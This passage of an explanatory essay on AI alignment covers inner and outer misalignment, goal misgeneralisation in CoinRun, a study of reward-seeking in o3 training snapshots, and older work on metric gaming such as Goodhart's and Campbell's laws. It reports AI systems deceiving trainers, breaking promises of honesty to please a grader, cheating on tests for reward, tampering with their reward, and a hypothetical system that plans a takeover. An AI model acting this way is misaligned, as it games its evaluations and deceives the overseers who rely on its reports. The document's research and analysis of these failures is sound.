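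Developers write the training objective but not the objective the model learns. Training adjusts a model based on its outputs on the training data, so it keeps any learned objective that leads to good outputs there. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent then earns the same reward whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that has learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

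Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways in which a learned objective can look right during training and still be wrong, using cleaning robots as examples:

- In *proxy alignment*, the model learns a stand-in for the training objective. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. One whose goal is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust may move on to the soil in a potted plant.
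- In *approximate alignment*, the model cannot represent the training objective exactly and learns something close to it.
- In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake keeps a bad goal harmless. A robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room as long as it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. If it learns otherwise, it stops.

Developers chose the proxies in the earlier examples, such as closed tickets. In proxy alignment, the model learns a proxy during training, and the developers may not know that it exists.

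Training may favour a proxy because it is simpler than the real objective or takes less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe. The training data may also fail to separate the proxy from the real objective. For example, pressing a button might light a lamp ten seconds later, with the reward given when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp, but a model whose objective is to press the button and one whose objective is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. Training compares only their behaviour, so it can't favour the model with the right objective.

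The most worrying possibility in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper is *deceptive alignment*, where a model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Much of this was conjecture at the time, and they wrote that the conditions under which training produces internal optimisers were very poorly understood. An assistant can also acquire a habit of sending password resets without any internal search. Later experiments therefore concentrated on behaviour.

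### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

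The researchers then tested the agent in levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had earned full reward in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue something other than its reward. If it got low reward because it kept running into enemies, that would be a failure of capability. The formal definition requires low reward and behaviour that is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary policy. It doesn't require internal search, so it covers more cases than inner misalignment in the strict 2019 sense.

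The game's automatically generated levels vary a great deal, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same place. Moving the coin to a random position in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued to learn in the changed levels, without any reward information there, also generalised to the coin.

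Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, and the agent apparently learned to treat collecting them as a goal rather than as a means of opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

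It is harder to establish what these agents had learned. The CoinRun agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin had at least some influence. The part of the agent that chose moves had also learned a different proxy from the part that predicted reward. "Move right" is a good summary of what the agent did in these levels, but there may have been no single goal behind it.

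### A wrong metric and a wrongly learned goal

When a proxy diverges from the human objective, the metric is wrong, and learning it perfectly doesn't help. In the boat race, for example, an agent that pursued its reward perfectly would have circled the lagoon forever. In inner misalignment, the metric may be right, but the model has learned something else. An agent that pursued its reward perfectly in CoinRun would have collected the coin wherever it was.

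The two failures also affect the metric differently. The CoinRun agent's reward fell in the new levels, whereas the boat's stayed high. A company that keeps counting solved problems after release will soon notice if its assistant sends everyone a password reset. This only helps if the company can still measure the reward, and many rewards depend on checks that are too expensive to continue.

More training also affects the two problems differently. Training harder on closed tickets makes the help desk worse. More training on the same CoinRun levels would probably change little, because running right already earns full reward there. The developer needs levels where running right doesn't lead to the coin.

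A system can have both a misspecified objective and inner misalignment, and the second can offset the first. Suppose a company rewards an AI assistant for closed support tickets, but only customers can close them, and they rarely do so before their problem is solved. The assistant learns to solve problems. Later, a software update lets it close tickets itself. An assistant whose goal was closed tickets would start closing every ticket, solved or not, but this one continues to solve problems. It is inner misaligned, because its goal is not the training objective, and customers are better off as a result.

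### Models that seek the reward itself

A model might also learn to pursue high reward for its own sake. This case is hard to classify as either goal misspecification or inner misalignment, because the model seems to have learned the training objective perfectly, yet doing the task is not its goal.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI models. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A *grader* is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as an automatic checker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act the same way, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

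The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing Python code and company leaders who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, because the models might then have imitated the description. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

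The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies. If a model uses a style in 80 percent of its programs when the grader likes it and the leaders don't, and in 30 percent when the leaders like it and the grader doesn't, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe both parties, because when they described only one, models guessed that the others would agree with it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. When the preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short programming tasks.

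The researchers then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the later snapshots sided more with the grader on average, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The most striking result comes from a task in which the model has promised to be honest but can complete the work only by breaking the promise:

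| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leaders preferred honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leaders preferred completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. Documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed the late snapshot, which had broken its promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though they also described the leaders as preferring completion.

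This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts its grader will prefer. It doesn't establish how the released o3 behaves, since these snapshots had no safety training. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party.

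There are signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

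A faulty metric can also produce a bad learned goal. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. If so, a developer who corrects the metric afterwards may still have a model with the wrong goal. A method called *inoculation prompting*, which words the training prompts so that they come closer to asking for the rewarded behaviour, reduces this effect but does not reliably remove it.

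Whether reward-seeking counts as inner misalignment depends on how we describe the training objective. Suppose staff at the help desk correctly judge whether the assistant solved each problem, and the assistant learns to seek their approval. It is inner misaligned if the objective was to solve problems, because it has learned a proxy, but not if the objective was to get approval. In either case, it will solve problems while staff are checking, and may stop when nobody checks or when it finds a way to influence their judgement. If the staff also make mistakes, the assistant has a reason to exploit those mistakes, and the result is ordinary proxy divergence.

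The remedy for CoinRun may not work here. Moving the coin during training meant that an agent pursuing the wrong goal lost reward, but a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates each new grader loses none, however varied the training.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Rohin Shah, who led the study of the agent that followed the "anti-expert", gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz with two scenarios. In the first, an AI system earns reward when programmers accept its changes to software, and the programmers always judge the changes correctly during training. After release, the system forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the system realises it is in training and writes useful changes to fool the programmers while it plans its takeover.

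Most of the researchers who took the quiz said that the first scenario was outer misalignment, and almost all said that the second was inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more detail, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous. Many of the researchers changed their minds after discussing it, so the quiz is better evidence that quick judgements are unreliable than that the concepts are incoherent.

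Shah also argues against classifying failures as outer or inner at all. The failure is inner if the system's objective was a useful change, as judged by a programmer, but outer if it was the probability that a programmer accepts the change. The training records fit both descriptions. A maze from Langosco and colleagues' study raises the same difficulty. The agent was trained with rewards for reaching a yellow line, then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which is a mistake only if the researchers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. Ngo suggests looking for the main cause, but this doesn't always help because many failures have no single main cause. Shah would keep the terms for two parts of a plan, giving the system good feedback and then making sure it generalises well from that feedback.

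One reply to the quiz proposes a test that avoids hypothetical rewards by asking whether the system was ever rewarded in training for doing the wrong thing. If it wasn't, the failure is inner, as in both scenarios. The test works only if reward depends on the system's behaviour and not on its reasons. Real training data also usually contain some mistaken rewards, and nobody has a rule for how many make a failure outer. Still, a company can answer most of the test's question from its records. The essay *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends deciding in advance what the reward has to cover and what the training process should take care of. A help desk might decide, for example, that the reward must distinguish solved from abandoned tickets, and that the training tickets must cover every product.

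John Wentworth argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that the CoinRun type of failure is an outer alignment failure. If a system that behaves badly after release had the best possible score in training, then the objective and the training environment together gave the highest score to a bad system, which is an outer failure. If it scored lower, the training process failed to find the highest-scoring system. Inner misalignment is therefore a separate problem only when training is imperfect, and especially when a model exploits those imperfections. Wentworth compares this to genes that increase their own chances of being inherited and persist even though they make the organism slightly less fit.

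Commenters on the essay objected that training never exactly matches the real world, so nearly every problem after release would count as outer misalignment. Hubinger's definition avoids this because it depends only on the objective, applied to all possible data. Wentworth later accepted that the disagreement was largely about whether to count failures to generalise as inner misalignment. He restated the argument to say that a system is aligned if its objective is right, it generalises without error, and training fully optimises the objective.

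That version is more useful than either label. The boat race fails the first condition and CoinRun fails the second. Wentworth is also right that a score always depends on the situations in which it is measured. If nearly all the tickets are about passwords, their average score is a poor proxy for solving customers' problems, even if staff judge every ticket correctly. But the company would fix this by changing the tickets, and would fix a reward for closing unsolved tickets by changing the reward, so it still needs to know whether the tickets or the reward is at fault.

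In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Alex Turner objects to the plan behind the terms. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to make diamonds. The developer writes a procedure that grades ideas by how many diamonds they would produce, then trains the system to care only about high grades. If this succeeds, the system cares about grades rather than diamonds, so it will look for ideas that the procedure grades too highly. The developer then needs a procedure that a very capable system cannot fool, which Turner thinks is both harder than the original problem and unnecessary. Turner sees reward as a tool for shaping the model, as a chisel shapes a statue, so it doesn't have to match the goal the developer wants the model to learn.

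Turner accepts one possible defence of the plan, that developers control the reward far better than they control what a model learns from it. He doesn't expect a precise theory of how rewards shape goals to arrive in time. For chess, where winning is easy to define, he would reward winning. All else equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad, which is reason enough not to reward closing unsolved tickets.

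The o3 results support Turner's warning, because a model that tracks its grader's preferences is the kind of system that would exploit a flawed grader. Turner also argued that agents probably wouldn't end up mainly pursuing their own reward. The results make that argument less reassuring but don't refute it, because a model can be influenced by a grader's preferences without caring mainly about reward.

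### Four versions of the support assistant

Of the four versions in the table, the reward-seeking assistant is the hardest to prevent. Random checks on live tickets would give it a reason to solve every problem if it couldn't predict or influence the checks, but they wouldn't change its goal. Testing snapshots of the model during training, as Højmark and colleagues did, could reveal reward-seeking early enough for developers to change the training, though nobody has shown which changes work best.

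| Version of the assistant | What goes wrong | Does the training metric reveal it after release? | Usual label | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric: rewarded for closed tickets | It closes tickets without solving problems | No, closures stay high | Outer misalignment | Rewarding only problems that a check confirms as solved |
| Right metric, wrong learned goal: rewarded for solved problems, but trained mostly on forgotten passwords | It offers password resets for billing problems | Yes, if the company still checks solutions | Inner misalignment | Training on the full range of tickets |
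| Reward-seeking: rewarded for correct staff verdicts, and learned to seek approval | It solves problems only when it expects a check | Only through checks that it does not expect | Disputed | No proven method; tests for reward-seeking during training, and unpredictable checks, may help |
| Right for the firm, wrong for customers: rewarded for savings, as the firm intends | It saves money by leaving costly problems unsolved | No, savings stay high | Neither, in ordinary usage | Giving customers influence over the objective, through contracts, competition or regulation |

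## What the older work on metric gaming already covers

Employees were closing unsolved tickets long before AI assistants were, and scholars have studied this kind of behaviour for at least fifty years. Whether the divergence between AI metrics and human objectives is just another case of Goodhart's law depends on what the older work claims, because people now use that name for several different claims.

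### Three laws about measures

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists can count money in several ways, and each country tended to target the count that had the most stable past relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the targeted counts. The oil shock of those years could have disturbed every count. Chance may also have played a part, since a count with an unusually stable record probably owes some of that stability to luck. But without that luck, the targeted counts would only become about as unreliable as the others, not worse.

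Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it. The *Lucas critique* in economics provides that analysis. People change their behaviour when the rules change, so patterns from the old rules are a poor guide to the new ones. Goodhart adds that authorities with a target also want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation by the people they regulate. A company that hopes to announce a high benchmark score has a similar reason not to examine closely how its model achieved it.

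In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise it by not recording some complaints. They could also raise it, and distort sentencing in the process, by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries, apparently including some that the burglar had not committed.

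Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but a comparison of census figures and vote counts in Chicago is more telling. People there trusted the census figures more, although officials took far greater precautions with the votes. Campbell thought people were right to do so, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

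Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the growth of auditing in British universities. Its famous sentence about measures and targets restates a remark by another scholar, Keith Hoskin. Strathern's example is an upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to get one. This can happen without anyone cheating. In the same way, a benchmark that every leading model nearly completes is of little use for choosing between them.

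Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities, Campbell's is about a number and the institution that uses it, and Strathern's is about how well a number still works as a measure. Only Campbell's covers harm. On the help desk, closed tickets became a weaker sign of solved problems, as Goodhart would expect, but describing the harm to customers requires Campbell's law. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who thinks that people usually mean Campbell's law when they cite Goodhart's. That seems right for most of the AI examples too.

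Strathern's wording is the most popular of the three laws and the least accurate as a general rule. The company that picked the best of 1,000 assistants by test score made that score a target, but it was still the best available guide to skill. None of the three laws includes an estimate of how hard a measure can be optimised before it becomes useless or harmful.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

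*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases where organisations reward behaviour they are trying to discourage. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims department by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because customers complain about getting too little money but often keep quiet about getting too much.

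Some of Kerr's other cases are weaker evidence. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees were plainly a bad idea, but Kerr doesn't give the rate for a county that pays the same for either finding, so we can't tell from these figures how much difference the fees made.

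Kerr suggests four reasons why such rewards are common. Managers like simple, objective numbers, tend to overlook less visible work, and sometimes care more about fairness or morality than about results. The fourth reason is hypocrisy, since the people who set the reward may be getting what they wanted. American judges, for example, promise to be tough on crime while defence lawyers pay for much of their campaigns. Similarly, if a help desk advertises solutions but wants savings, pointing out the mismatch won't get its metric fixed, because the metric already serves its real goal.

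Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that rewarding one thing while hoping for another is often sensible. Organisations have conflicting goals, and no reward can make them consistent. A police force's official purpose is to fight crime, but its officers also need to do something close to social work, and rewarding only the official purpose would hurt the public. Boettger and Greer would rather teach people to handle inconsistent demands than expect the organisation to remove them. This advice depends on people caring about the unrewarded goal. A language model may also behave well in ways that its current reward ignores, but further training on that reward can gradually remove the good behaviour.

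### How strong should a reward be?

Kerr's cases show that a reward can be wrong, but not how strong a flawed reward should be. Economists have studied that question in simplified models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Incentive pay, which earlier models treated mainly as a way to get more effort, then also affects how the worker divides that effort among tasks. For example, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores argue that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

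Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. Suppose a teacher is happy to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how they are divided. A day with x hours on tested skills and y hours on untested ones is worth √x + √y. On a fixed wage, the teacher divides the day equally, as the school asks, and the day is worth 4. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher will spend all eight hours on tested skills, and the day will be worth about 2.8. The teacher would then have to work 16 hours for the day to be worth 4 again.

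In general, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Wang and Huang built their model of AI evaluation on this work, although the system in their model shifts only part of its effort to the measured qualities.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that don't require a better measure. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak incentives. Similarly, an AI developer could train one model to write code that passes tests, and have a different model, which was never rewarded for passing them, review the code. An employer can also restrict what workers may do, which is most useful when their performance is hard to judge. Limits on which files an AI agent can change serve the same purpose.

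*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. *Distortion* is how differently the measure and true value respond to a worker's actions, and *risk* comes from noise in the measure. Distortion can have an effect even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

Suppose the worker can take two actions. Each unit of effort on either adds 1 to the employer's value, so the value weights are (1, 1). The measure responds only to the first action, so the measured weights are (1, 0). Effort on an action costs the worker half its square, and the employer pays b for every unit of the measure. The worker adds effort to the first action until another unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at an effort of b. The second action earns nothing, so the worker never does it. The employer's value is then b, the worker's cost is b²/2, and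 the surplus they share is b − b²/2. (Pay only moves money between them, so it doesn't affect the total.)

| Incentive strength, b | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

With a perfect measure, the worker would put one unit of effort into each action, for a surplus of 1. With the distorted measure, the surplus is at most 0.5, at a strength of 1. It falls to zero at a strength of 2, and at a strength of 3 the two would be better off if nobody had done any work.

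The loss in this example comes entirely from overdoing the first action. No one deceives anyone, and the measure is accurate about what it covers. The second action gets no effort however strong the incentive is, so a stronger incentive takes nothing away from it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the system takes resources away from whatever the proxy omits. The example's implications for AI are limited because the value itself never falls, and few companies mind how hard their software works. For the example to apply, the excess has to burden someone who matters, as ever-longer chatbot replies burden readers.

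In this model, the best achievable share of the surplus is the square of the cosine of the angle between the value weights and the measured weights. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. Measuring the neglected action even crudely helps a lot. With measured weights of (1, 0.5), the share rises to 90 percent. But some actions raise the measure and lower the value. Suppose the second action is persuading customers to give up, so that the value weights are (1, −1) and the measured weights are (1, 1). The angle is now 90 degrees, and any incentive produces equal amounts of good and harm, so the best incentive strength is zero.

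A high correlation in past data doesn't rule this out. Closed tickets and solved problems may rise and fall together for years because both fall whenever a product breaks, even if the easiest way to close a ticket is to put the customer off.

The part of the theory about risk applies less well to AI. People dislike uncertain pay, so an employer with a noisy measure has to compensate them for the risk or weaken the incentive. A model needs no such compensation, but noise still matters, mainly because choosing the versions with the highest scores favours those that scored well by luck.

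### When people come to want the number

In these economic models, workers want money both before and after the incentive is introduced. Other researchers have studied how a measure can change what people are trying to do.

In 2012, the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler gave the name *surrogation* to a common mistake managers make, treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may start to believe that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction. In their experiments, incentive pay made the mistake more common. But managers still made it without the incentive, and even when favouring the measure cost them money, so financial incentives can't fully explain it. Paying managers on several measures instead of one reduced the mistake, as did letting them choose the strategy, though taking part in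 the discussion without choosing did not seem to help. A later experiment found that just seeing a measure can lead managers to make the mistake.

Surrogation is more useful for understanding AI developers than for understanding their models. A team might adopt a benchmark as a rough measure of programming ability and, a year later, treat the benchmark as if it were the ability itself. The experiments suggest that this can happen even when nobody's pay or promotion depends on the score.

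The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *value capture* goes further, because it changes people's values as well as their beliefs. It occurs when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler, often numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over. For example, someone who takes up walking for their health ends up caring about the step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something ends up wanting citations. Nguyen objects that institutions design such numbers to suit their own purposes and to work for everyone, so the numbers can't fit the details of one person's life. People in this state sincerely want the score, so they aren't gaming it, and they would deny that it has diverged from their goal.

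John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, try to unite all such cases under the name *proxy failure*. A regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select among agents. The agents compete, and whatever raises the proxy most easily tends to spread. In colonial Hanoi, the regulator was the government, which paid for rats' tails, and people cut off the tails and released the rats. The paper finds the same structure in the brain's reward chemistry and in peahens that choose mates by their tails. This is a helpful way to think about AI because the agents don't have to intend anything, so an assistant can learn to close unsolved tickets without planning to cheat.

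The word "goal" fits the government in Hanoi, which wanted fewer rats, but not natural selection, which doesn't want anything. If a system's goal is whatever an observer thinks the system is for, an observer can find proxy failure almost anywhere. This is less of a problem for AI training, because developers and users are people with goals, even if they can't state them precisely.

### Connecting the older work to AI

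Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract. No employment contract covers everything that could happen, because people can't foresee every case, and many of the cases they do foresee are too expensive to write down or impossible for a court to check. Most jobs still get done reasonably well because law and social norms fill the gaps. If a vase appears in the path of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, the worker will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes will knock the vase over.

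Contracts always leave some terms unstated, and the comparison explains why adding more terms to a reward will never make it complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out the unstated terms as people do. Language models are much better at this than the robot, because their training text includes a great deal about vases and how people react when someone breaks one. But AISI's tests for cheating showed that knowing an unstated term is not enough to make a model follow it.

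Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to match specification problems to Goodhart's Law more closely in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). They started with the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does), and added two more. The *model specification* is the best objective that the designer's chosen formal language can express, and the *implementation specification* is the code that runs. They matched the gaps between these five to types of Goodhart effect.

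| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formal language can't fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer picks a worse objective than the language allows, as in the boat race | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system tampers with its reward or its inputs | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system fails in new situations or learns its own goal | Any of the four, within the learned goal |

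Their example of tampering is a game where an agent should deliver diamonds. If the agent can change its own reward function to count rocks too, it can increase its reward without delivering more diamonds. The suggested remedy for tampering is to remove the agent's incentive to interfere, while the remedy for a faulty objective is to take the objective less literally. The mapping is useful to the extent that it helps a developer choose between these remedies.

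It is less convincing at the top of the table. With the 1,000 assistants, the regressional effect came from luck in the samples, so testing on more tickets would have reduced it. More data won't reduce the error from a formal language that can't express what the designer wants, because that error is systematic. Krakovna and Kumar doubt this dividing line, since a poor formal language could also produce extremal effects. They also couldn't find a single place for adversarial effects, because an adversary can exploit almost any gap.

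In a comment on the post, Evan Hubinger matched outer alignment to the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment to part of the gap between the design specification and what the system does. Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but not about outer alignment, because tampering comes after the design specification and Krakovna would still call it an outer alignment problem. In a review a year later, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping but took the lack of discussion as a sign that connecting such schemes is less valuable than it had seemed.

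### How much of the AI problem is old

There is a strong case that older work already covers AI metrics. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. When such an office counted successful placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. The help desk example differs only in its technology. A school experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to particular test questions. They defended themselves by pointing out that everyone had agreed to define success as a higher score on that test. Benchmark questions that leak into a model's training data have the same effect, usually without anyone planning it.

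Many of the remedies also apply to AI. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) recommends imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it, using several metrics, randomly varying their weights, including human judgement, and treating a metric as a minimum standard instead of a target to maximise. Sometimes the best choice is to stop measuring. AI developers use versions of most of these remedies, and early stopping limits how far a system optimises a metric.

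Manheim warns that keeping a metric secret can damage trust, since people reasonably want to know how others will judge them. This concern doesn't apply to a model in training, but secrecy also protects the metric less in that setting. Every reward gives the model some information about what the metric favours, so after millions of attempts it can learn to satisfy a metric that nobody has described to it. Secrecy should work better for a selection metric that developers consult only occasionally.

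A more important difference is that incentives act on people who already exist, while training shapes the model itself. If a school stops paying bonuses for test scores, a teacher can go back to teaching as before, but a model may keep the habits it learned from a bad reward even after developers correct the reward. Economic theory is therefore more useful for predicting which behaviour a reward will encourage than for predicting what kind of model training will produce.

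Goodhart's law covers much less than the older work as a whole, and four kinds of failure fall outside it.

The software that ranked patients by their expected medical costs relied on a poor measure of need even before anyone optimised it. This error falls under research on construct validity rather than Goodhart's law, which describes how the relationship between a measure and a goal changes under optimisation pressure. Kerr's insurance company is a similar case, since counting complaints would have missed overpayments even if no employee had ever noticed the gap.

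**Goals that a model learns.** Krakovna and Kumar suggest treating a learned goal as a proxy. In CoinRun, "move right" was an excellent proxy for "get the coin" until the coin was moved. Nobody had chosen this proxy or knew it was there, and the reward was correct, so a developer who took Goodhart's law as a reason to distrust the reward would have missed the problem. Statisticians have long known that a pattern can hold in one set of data and fail in another, which covers part of the problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization* addresses the rest. The nearest human parallel to a model that seeks its grader's approval is value capture, in which people come to care about a metric for its own sake, but evidence about people is not evidence about neural networks.

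**Disputes over whose objective counts.** Manheim points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assume a coherent goal that people understand. A committee whose members want incompatible things has no such goal, and choosing a metric can't create one. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise, and accepts that the result may be tolerable rather than best. Kerr's point about hypocrisy and Boettger and Greer's point about conflicting demands also apply. Political philosophy and social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, are much more useful for these disputes than any work on gaming.

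**Preferences that the system alters.** If a music app changes what a listener enjoys, the score has no fixed goal to diverge from. Baker's model and Holmstrom and Milgrom's can't represent this because they treat what the employer values as fixed. Nguyen's work addresses it directly, and Carroll and colleagues have modelled it mathematically.

So scholars already knew about three of the four, although Goodhart's law leaves them out. Learned goals are the main exception, because none of the agents in the older literature got their aims from the metric.

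Someone could still defend the claim by stretching Goodhart's law until it covers all four. Manheim and Garrabrant note that later writers have already widened it well beyond Goodhart's original statement. This has some benefit, since "Goodhart's law" is a memorable warning to anyone about to trust a number. But Goodhart's original claim could be tested, because it implied that the measures of money that central banks targeted should have broken down more than the others. If the law also covers scores that were always biased, correct rewards that produce bad goals, and goals that nobody agrees on, no result would count against it. It would also be useless for deciding what to do, since biased scores call for a better measure, bad goals learned from correct rewards call for more varied training, and disputed goals call for a political settlement.

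The narrow version is worth keeping because a manager can use it to investigate how much of the mismatch would disappear if nobody had optimised the metric. On the help desk, the trained assistant closed 40 of every 100 tickets without solving the problem, and 30 of those 40 cases would have disappeared without the optimisation.
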